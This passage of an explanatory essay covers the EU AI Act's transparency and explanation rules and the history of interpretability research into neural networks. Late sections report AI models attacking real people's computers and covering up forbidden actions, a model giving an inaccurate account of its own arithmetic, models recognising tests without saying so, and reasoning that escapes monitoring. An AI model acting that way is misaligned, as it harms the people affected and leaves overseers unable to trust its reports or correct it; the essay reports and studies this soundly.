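| Proposed AI Act, 2021 | opacity | Why high-risk systems need transparency |
| Proposed liability directive, 2022 (introduction) | opacity, the so-called "black box" effect | Why victims struggle to prove a claim |
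| Proposed liability directive, 2022 (recitals) | opacity | The same |
| AI Act, 2024 | "opacity and complexity" | Why high-risk systems need transparency |

The phrase appears in three of these five documents, but not in the Act. Officials used it when explaining a policy to the public and left it out of the text that courts would apply. An amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved further from the black box metaphor. Its recitals list "a lack of transparency" among the risks that the high-risk rules address.

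"Opacity" is no more precise than "black box". The Act doesn't specify whether the word covers trade secrets, a reader's lack of training, or networks that nobody understands. The drafters paired "opacity" with "complexity", so they seem to have considered the two distinct, although complexity is one of the main causes of opacity.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The liability proposal dealt with the problem of proof without requiring anyone to understand the model. Suppose that an employer's recruitment program rejects a qualified woman, and that its provider never tested it for bias against women, as the AI Act requires. Under ordinary rules she might have to prove that the missing test led to her rejection, which she could hardly do without access to the program. The directive would have helped her in two ways:

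- A court could order the provider to disclose evidence about the system. If the provider refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty.
- Once she had shown the breach, and that it had probably influenced the program's output, the court could presume that it had caused that output. The provider could then try to prove otherwise.

This addressed the difficulty described in the White Paper better than any duty to explain would have, because it put the burden of opacity on the party best able to reduce it. But member states and industry disagreed about whether the directive was necessary, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, contains similar presumptions, but it covers only injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not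 help the rejected applicant.

### What a provider must supply

The reason for the Act's transparency rules is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, a copy of the official text. It states that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works" and to judge its strengths and limitations. The binding rule is more modest. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions for use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the Commission's online edition, lists what the instructions must contain. For an invented neural network that scores loan applicants, the main entries might look like this:

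| Required information | What the provider might write |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Loans of up to €20,000 to adults |
| Accuracy, and what affects it | Of applicants given a 10% risk, 11% failed to repay in tests; less reliable for people with under a year of bank records |
| Foreseeable risks | May refuse recent immigrants too often, because their foreign records are missing |
| Performance for particular groups | Error rates by sex and age |
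| Input data | Twelve months of bank records without gaps |
| Features that help to explain outputs | A tool that shows how the score changes when one input changes |
| Human oversight | A loan officer should review scores close to the cut-off |
| Logs | How to store and read the record of each score |

A provider could complete the whole table by testing the network from outside, without knowing what any of its weights does. The Act requires the entry on explaining outputs only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no feature for explaining its outputs can argue that it has nothing to describe.

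It is unclear what it means to "interpret" an output. The bank may need to know only what a score means, for example that about 10 in 100 applicants with this score fail to repay. Or it may need to know why this applicant got this score. Recital 72 and the right to an explanation later in the Act give some support to the second, more demanding reading. But Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which could also fit the first. The AI Act has no rule equivalent to the American consumer finance regulator's earlier warning to lenders not to use a model so complex that they could not give reasons for a refusal.

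The other duties are also mostly about documents, testing and supervision. Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically so that people can later reconstruct what happened. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. The 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which the final version changed to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

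Article 11 comes closest to requiring knowledge of how a network computes. The provider must describe the system's "general logic" and the "relevance of the different parameters" in technical documentation for the authorities. A provider could probably meet the first requirement by describing the network's layout, its training data and the error that training was meant to reduce. The second is harder to apply because engineers use "parameters" to mean weights, and nobody could state the relevance of a billion of them one by one. The drafters presumably meant factors such as income and debt, whose influence a provider can estimate by changing them and running the network again.

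The European Parliament wanted a more demanding rule. The text it adopted in June 2023 would have required providers to use every technical means available in the current state of the art to make outputs interpretable to themselves and to users. This duty would have grown as researchers learned more about the insides of networks, though it would not have required complete knowledge of a network, which no available method could supply. The final Article 13 dropped the duty, so a provider in 2030 may be able to comply using methods that were standard in 2020.

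These duties depend on what a system is used for, and they apply even when anyone can read how it works. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and its technology section starts with symbolic AI and expert systems. A modern version of MYCIN, which could print the rules behind its advice, would therefore face the same duties as a neural network used for the same purpose. This is reasonable, since a readable rule can still be wrong, as the pneumonia researchers found with asthma. The equal treatment also suggests that the black box metaphor had little influence on the form of the duties.

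The Act probably depends too much on human overseers. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, but it leaves providers and deployers to work out how to prevent this. In the American trial with chest X-rays, heatmaps did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model. The testing and checks for biased data that the Act also requires are more likely to reveal such a fault, and to do so before the system reaches a hospital.

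### Article 86: reasons from the deployer

The Commission's original proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. Parliament proposed a right to an explanation of a decision, including its "main parameters" and the related input data. The negotiators kept the right but shortened the list of what an explanation must include.

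The final text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, recruitment, education, policing and migration, but not safety components of critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

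Article 86 differs from the GDPR mainly in that it applies even when a human makes the final decision. A system can also be high-risk when a human is involved, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, which Kowalski summarises in *AI Act* (2026) for the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

Suppose a university uses software to predict how likely each applicant is to finish a course. A tutor reads every application and rejects an applicant whose predicted chance is 41%. The GDPR may not help this applicant, because a person made the decision after considering more than the prediction. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the university would have to tell her what the prediction was for, how the tutor used it, and the main grounds for the rejection, such as weak marks in mathematics.

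The university may not have to tell her why the software predicted 41%. This hardly matters if the tutor gave the figure little weight. But if the tutor rejected everyone below 50%, an explanation that omitted the reasons for the prediction would omit most of the reasons for the decision. She could then probably use the GDPR after all, since the SCHUFA ruling covers scores that others draw on strongly. Article 86 therefore matters most when a score influenced the person making the decision but did not settle the result.

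A university will usually have bought the software, so it depends on the provider's instructions for any information it can pass on about how the program reached 41%. Article 13 sets the minimum those instructions must contain.

The penalties are also uncertain. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, but not for breaches of Article 86, so each country must set its own penalty for a refusal to explain. The 2026 amendment made an exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a company's own general-purpose model or embedded in very large online platforms. For these systems, the Office can impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision.

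### Explanation in place of disclosure

The political scientist Madalina Busuioc and the legal scholars Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada criticised the original proposal's idea of transparency. In *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), they argued that explaining what systems do had displaced an older meaning of transparency, which is disclosing information so that outsiders can hold an organisation to account. The change protected secrecy, because a company can explain why it refused one applicant while withholding its data, test results and reasons for using the system.

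Much of the final Act supports this criticism. Recital 27 describes transparency as traceability, explainability, and informing deployers and affected people, but does not mention publication. Providers must show their technical documentation to the authorities, who must keep it confidential. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient. A public database lists high-risk systems, but entries for policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see.

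The criticism is less accurate about disclosure between companies. The deployer receives instructions for use that include error rates, known risks and details of the data, which is much more than an explanation of individual outputs. A rejected applicant gets only a notice that the deployer used a high-risk system and, on request, an explanation. She can also complain to an authority, though she may not know what to complain about.

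*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise a breach of the law. It should therefore cover the system's purpose, the personal data and other inputs used, and how these led to the result. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to explain. People could then take what they learned to an authority. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

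Explaining decisions without being asked is a good idea, because few people will request an explanation if they have never heard of the system. But BEUC expects too much when it suggests that these explanations could reveal biased data or inadequate testing. The deployer has usually seen neither the training data nor the full test records, and has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself. The reasons for one refusal also cannot reveal discrimination against a group, as Edwards and Veale had noted of the GDPR. An authority or a researcher needs disclosure to find such discrimination.

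BEUC also relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment on the GDPR, arguing that the same standard should apply because both laws use the word "meaningful". A court may well agree, since it would be odd for the word to mean less in the newer law. But the GDPR requires information about "the logic involved", whereas Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could argue that Article 86 therefore requires less information about the calculation.

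The 2026 amendment reduced public disclosure but did not change the right to an explanation. The Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even if it is used in an area the Act lists as high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring such providers to register. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that the legislators kept the requirement but removed the provider's reasons for the exemption and the countries where it sells the system from the public entry. A job applicant who asks a company using such a system for an explanation may now be told that Article 86 doesn't apply and be unable to look up why, a pattern that Busuioc, Curtin and Almada had described.

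Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies. According to the European Parliament and Council, these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, and the market surveillance authority must respond without undue delay. The change is a small loss for a body with strong powers of its own, and it may help a body that lacks technical staff.

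### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

| System | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as credit and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

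For machinery, the Commission must now instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EDRi objects that the machinery rules were not designed for problems such as opacity and the monitoring of workers.

The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover the right to an explanation, which is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. The amendment kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so this right has formally applied since that day. The Austrian social affairs ministry had given the same date in a consumer manual written before the amendment (Sozialministerium, 2025).

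The right in Article 86 seems to have almost no effect in practice yet, for two reasons. First, it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Second, under Article 111, the Act applies to "operators" of systems that went on sale or into use before those rules begin only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that "operators" includes deployers. Every listed system that a bank or employer uses today went into use before December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't appear to apply to any of them.

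A deployer who refused to explain a decision today would have the stronger case, because the exemption refers to the whole regulation and makes no exception for Article 86. A court could still decide otherwise. Annex III already lists the sensitive uses, and the recital describes the exemption as a way to give providers more time, which is a poor reason to deny an explanation to someone a deployer has rejected.

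The exemption could also last for years. The original Act exempted systems in use before 2 August 2026, and the amendment postponed that cutoff by 16 months. The exemption now covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company could put a recruitment program on the market in November 2027 and still be selling identical copies in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. EDRi warns that this gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

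How long an exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change of design. If retraining a network on new data counts, most exemptions will end quickly, because credit and recruitment models go out of date as the economy changes and need retraining. If only a new layout or purpose counts, a system could remain exempt even when its weights are entirely different from those of the version first sold.

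Borrowers will lose least from the delay because they can use the GDPR and the new consumer credit rules. The delay matters more for people like the university applicant, whom a human rejected after seeing a score.

Few countries were ready to handle complaints. Member states were required to appoint supervisory authorities by August 2025. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported that only five (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had formally notified the Commission of their central contact point. Three more notifications were provisional.

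### Waiting for the standards

The Act leaves the details of "sufficiently transparent" to technical standards. Once the Commission accepts a European standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it works equally well. Most companies will therefore probably do what the standard specifies and little more.

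In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. One of their drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the legislators cited the late standards as a main reason for postponing the duties, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. EDRi replied that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

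In May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Kowalski expected the final version by the end of the year. The Act also requires guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, but not on Article 86.

The standard will have to specify whether a bank must be able to learn why an applicant got her score or only what the score means. If it requires reasons, it will also have to specify how a provider should check them, since LIME and SHAP can give different reasons for the same score. If it required only "an explanation method", a provider could add whichever one was easiest to install.

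## 2017 to 2026: research that studies networks from inside

A provider can add LIME or SHAP to a scoring program without anyone learning what the program's weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out. Critics complain that the black box metaphor hid progress in understanding networks. If they are right, most of that progress should be in this field.

### Neurons and circuits in an image network

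The work started with InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers call each sum inside a network, such as h1 in the two-input example, a neuron. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made pictures of what InceptionV1's neurons responded to. They began with random noise, changed every pixel slightly to make a chosen neuron more active, and repeated this until a picture emerged. The pictures for neurons in early layers showed edges and textures, and those for later layers showed eyes, fur and buildings.

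Such a picture shows what a neuron responds to but not how it does so. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, used the network's weights to explain how. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its strongest connections come from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows make the car neuron more active at the top of the part of the image it covers and less active at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. The weights therefore roughly describe a car, with windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues called such a group of neurons and the weights connecting them a circuit.

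Researchers can check a description of a circuit by building the circuit from it, a more demanding test than any saliency map has passed. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded to curves much as the trained one did.

Other neurons made no apparent sense. The most famous one responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to several unrelated things. In another puzzling case, the car neuron fed into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs.

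### More concepts than neurons

The researchers suspected that the network represented more concepts than it had neurons. It could do this by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that every neuron took part in several unrelated concepts. They called this superposition. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a study of tiny networks in its series of papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Superposition did occur in these networks, and the researchers could follow how it arose.

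Here is an invented case with three concepts and only two neurons:

| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered values for cat, car, boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Neuron 1 changes for all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But the two neurons together identify the concept correctly as long as the picture contains only one. If it contains a cat and a car, each concept gets half its proper value. If it contains all three, both neurons are at 0, as if the picture were empty. Superposition therefore works only if concepts seldom occur together. It suits language well because each sentence mentions very few of the things people write about.

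### Sparse autoencoders

If a network uses superposition, studying its neurons one at a time will not reveal its concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the list of numbers that the original network produces at one layer, f is a much longer list of "features", and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c over many examples to minimise

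‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which favours solutions where most features are 0, and λ sets the weight of this term. Researchers usually keep the columns of V at a fixed length, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making f tiny and V huge.

In the table above, each row of W is one concept's pattern across the two neurons, such as (−0.5, 0.87) for a car. V holds the same patterns as columns, and b and c are 0. These settings produce the values in the table's last column. The penalty makes them slightly too small. If the right value for a feature is 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the feature's value is 0.9.

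The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into thousands of features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), including one for DNA sequences and one for Arabic script. The following year, Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot. When researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, the chatbot described itself as the bridge, which was good evidence that the feature affected the output and was not merely correlated with it.

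But the rebuilt numbers leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace x with x̂ and let the language model continue, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for one layer, and an account of the whole network would need autoencoders at many layers. Researchers are reading an imperfect copy, which is the same fidelity problem that TREPAN's decision trees had in the 1990s.

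### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Features are only the parts. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability*, from a company that develops these methods commercially, describes circuits as combining features into algorithms. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to find such combinations in a working chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jack Lindsey and colleagues described the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method works roughly as follows:

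1. Train a relative of the autoencoder, called a transcoder, whose features predict what parts of the network will compute next. Rebuilding the current activity is not enough for this purpose.
2. Run the chatbot on one prompt and list the active features. Add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw this as a graph.
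4. Remove the weak connections and group features that mean much the same.
5. Go back to the original network, suppress or insert a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One prompt asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the intermediate step, which it never wrote down. (The graph also contained a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the step was not the only route.)

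Another prompt was 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the sum at around 92, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 must give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one it had used. The hint experiments had shown that written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, and here researchers could compare a model's explanation with the calculation itself.

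*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's later work, adds that the same study traced how the model planned rhymes in advance and which circuits it shared between languages. However, Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Even in the successful cases, the graph covered only a fraction of what the network computed. Given these limits, the method would probably not show why a model refused a particular loan.

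### "Resolved" in 2023, urgent in 2025

In 2023 the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence on language models to a House of Lords committee. It wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models.

The firm's claim was false. The leading result that year was Bricken and colleagues' work on a model with a single layer, and nobody could have done the same for a commercial chatbot. The firm's reference to open-source models suggests that it may have confused complexity with secrecy. Publishing a model's weights removes only the secrecy. The firm also invests in AI companies, so it had a reason to want legislators to worry less.

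In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI developers do not understand how their own systems work and that people outside the field are right to be alarmed. He expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted researchers to be able to examine a model for dangerous tendencies before then, much as a doctor uses a brain scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei also noted that lenders cannot use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires them to give reasons.

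Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which repeats the overstatement in Knight's 2017 article. He also had a vested interest, since Anthropic was known for this research and his essay asked other companies and governments to support it. But he described the state of knowledge much more accurately than Andreessen Horowitz had.

### Disappointing results in 2025

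A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that sparse autoencoders did badly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared classifiers built on an autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's raw activity whose weights are learned from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. The autoencoder classifiers were worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to put less effort into autoencoders.

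Others had similar trouble. According to show notes from the podcast Latent Space, classifiers trained on a network's raw activity sometimes beat those built on autoencoder features at detecting hallucination, harmful intent and personal data. This casts doubt on the theory behind autoencoders as well as their usefulness, because features that matched the concepts the network actually uses should have been an excellent starting point for detecting them.

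In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that a decade of interpretability research had produced little of practical use. They cited methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, from saliency maps to autoencoders. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months working out how a 70-billion-weight model answered multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held up only partly when they changed the format of the questions.

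Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument was that a model, whose file may take up a terabyte, probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. People forecast the weather without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott suggested studying networks at a higher level too, for example by finding the overall pattern of activity that goes with honesty.

That is a strong argument that people will never understand a whole network the way they can understand a ten-row table. It is a weaker argument against answering one question at a time about a network. The Dallas result, for example, did not require a full account of Claude.

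DeepMind's team took roughly this view in December 2025. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with test tasks to measure its progress. Nanda, who leads the team, gave the same reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and stressed testing ideas on current models.

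Researchers continue to use autoencoders for exploration. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still described them as valuable in *Circuits Updates* in June, and were extending them to whole turns of a conversation. This is consistent with DeepMind's result. A probe needs labelled examples of its target, so it is the better tool when a researcher already knows what to look for. An autoencoder's list of features can reveal something nobody suspected, as the list of pneumonia rules did with asthma.

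### Reading unspoken words in 2026

Two methods from Anthropic in 2026 translate a model's internal activity into language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) kept the idea of rebuilding x, the numbers from a layer, but replaced the list of features with a written description. They made two copies of the language model. One copy receives the numbers and writes a text about them, and the other tries to reproduce the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals.

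The descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for problems and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, although it had not written so. The company confirmed its case studies with independent methods.

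Training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If the text "a nurse asking about night shifts in Ohio" lets the second copy rebuild the numbers, the pair gets its reward even if the first copy made up the detail about Ohio. Like LIME, the method is best used to suggest what to check.

Anthropic announced the other result, J-space, on 6 July. It relies on a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope measures how much a number later in the network changes when a number at an earlier layer rises slightly. Researchers average these slopes across many positions in many texts to get one table per layer. Multiplying a layer's current activity by its table shows which words that activity is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them.

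Averaging is also the lens's weakness. Suppose the slopes connecting one internal number to the word "Texas" are 2, 2 and 3 at three positions and 41 at a fourth because of noise. The average is 12, which is not close to any of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activity into clusters, calculating a separate table for each, and combining the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The new version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

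Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the original lens to find a small part of Claude's activity, called J-space, that holds concepts the model can report and work with. *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) reports that when the researchers removed J-space, flexible reasoning broke down, but automatic tasks such as writing fluent text were unaffected. This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses J-space to reason, because the researchers changed the model's activity instead of only observing it.

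The announcement attracted attention mainly because what it described resembled human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, saw several close similarities to the "global neuronal workspace", a theory they helped develop, which holds that people become conscious of information when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. But Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the company had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. *J-Space* opened by expressing some weariness at another claim to have read a model's thoughts.

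J-space covers only a small part of the network, so much of the network remains opaque. According to Axios, far more automatic computation happens beneath it. The lens also gives its results as words, so it presumably misses anything the model represents that has no convenient word. Someone reading J-space can see that a model is considering Texas but may not see which computations led to it.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

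Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, but in October 2026 disputed much of what people had concluded from it. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata called a working hypothesis, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation and that researchers could study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder.

The essay reinterprets the original examples. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article. The car neuron feeds into dog neurons, but Cammarata found nothing later in the network that reassembles those pieces to recover the car. If the network had stored the car there for later use, some neuron should read it out. Cammarata knew of no other published circuit of that kind.

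Cammarata's best evidence is a new version of InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but added design improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. According to the superposition theory, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. The smaller versions instead used broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

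The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

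Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated functions because their original function broadens during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron combined unrelated things. Another neuron, which responded to the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions because the analysis tool examined only earlier words, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

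As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on how strong a neuron's response must be to count. Suppose that in every 10,000 words, a neuron responds with strength 10 to one word, always "Titanic", and with strength 1 to a hundred others. A researcher who looks at the strongest responses will label it the Titanic neuron. But the weak responses add up to 100, so the label describes only about a tenth of the neuron's activity. The essay leaves open whether the weak responses matter to the rest of the network.

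MIT Technology Review covered the dispute on 19 October 2026 in *"We were looking at it wrong"*. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

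Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so they need not conflict. In the two-input network, a researcher could correctly label h1 "at least one input is 1" and h2 "both inputs are 1", and every neuron would be accounted for. But the output could be h1 − 2·h2, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, or h1 − h2, which is 1 when either or both are. The researcher could not tell from the labels which of these the network computes. In a network with billions of weights, a researcher who has labelled every neuron may still know very little about what the network will do. Neither figure is based on an agreed unit of understanding, and Hilton's is best read as "almost nothing".

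The essay is probably right that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. The retrained image network is persuasive evidence, partly because Cammarata has published it for others to browse. It shows less about language models. Cammarata and colleagues have promised technical results on those, but so far they have given mainly estimates from small samples. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

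People may also struggle to understand a network even when they can read all its parts. In an extract from Grace Huckins's book on AI in science, summarised in a November *Media Monitor* from Newsroom America, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried teaching such knowledge instead of describing it. Chess grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate ideas used by the chess program AlphaZero, and then solved such puzzles better than before. Their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely.

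### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its original main aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad behaviour that a model does not reveal in its text and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while still doing some basic research.

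Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2025 experiments at Google DeepMind, models that needed to write out a hard calculation could not easily hide what they were doing. That protection weakens if models can do harder calculations without writing anything.

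Another reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what had led a model to act as it did, and they could not rely on the model's own account to find out.

Two of the most prominent teams, DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's over the following year, stopped treating a complete account of a network as their main goal. Cammarata could still be right, since a team may put urgent safety work first even if neurons are readable. But if these teams had thought full understanding was close, they would have had a strong reason to finish it first.

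### Did the phrase hide progress?

To test the complaint, one can compare what researchers could do at each date with what the public was hearing:

| Year | What researchers could do | What others wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Make pictures of what neurons in image networks respond to | Knight: no one really knows how the most advanced algorithms work |
| 2020 | Trace some circuits in one image network | European Commission: AI has a "black box-effect" |
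| 2023 | Find features in a one-layer language model | Pichai: "you can't quite tell why it said this" |
| 2023 | The same | Andreessen Horowitz: the problem is resolved |
| 2025 | Trace some of the steps behind an answer, for about a quarter of prompts tried | Amodei: developers do not understand their own systems |
| 2026 | Read some concepts a model does not write down; label most neurons in a language model, by Cammarata's estimate | Headlines: AI is not a black box |

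Each statement that networks were opaque was roughly right, at least for the systems that companies were selling. Knight and Pichai also mentioned that understanding was improving. The European Commission's 2020 paper did not need to discuss the circuits in InceptionV1, because they would not have helped an authority investigate a credit scoring program. Ignorance of progress could have changed the law in only one case, the European Parliament's rejected proposal to require the best available technique, and Parliament clearly expected progress when it drafted that proposal.

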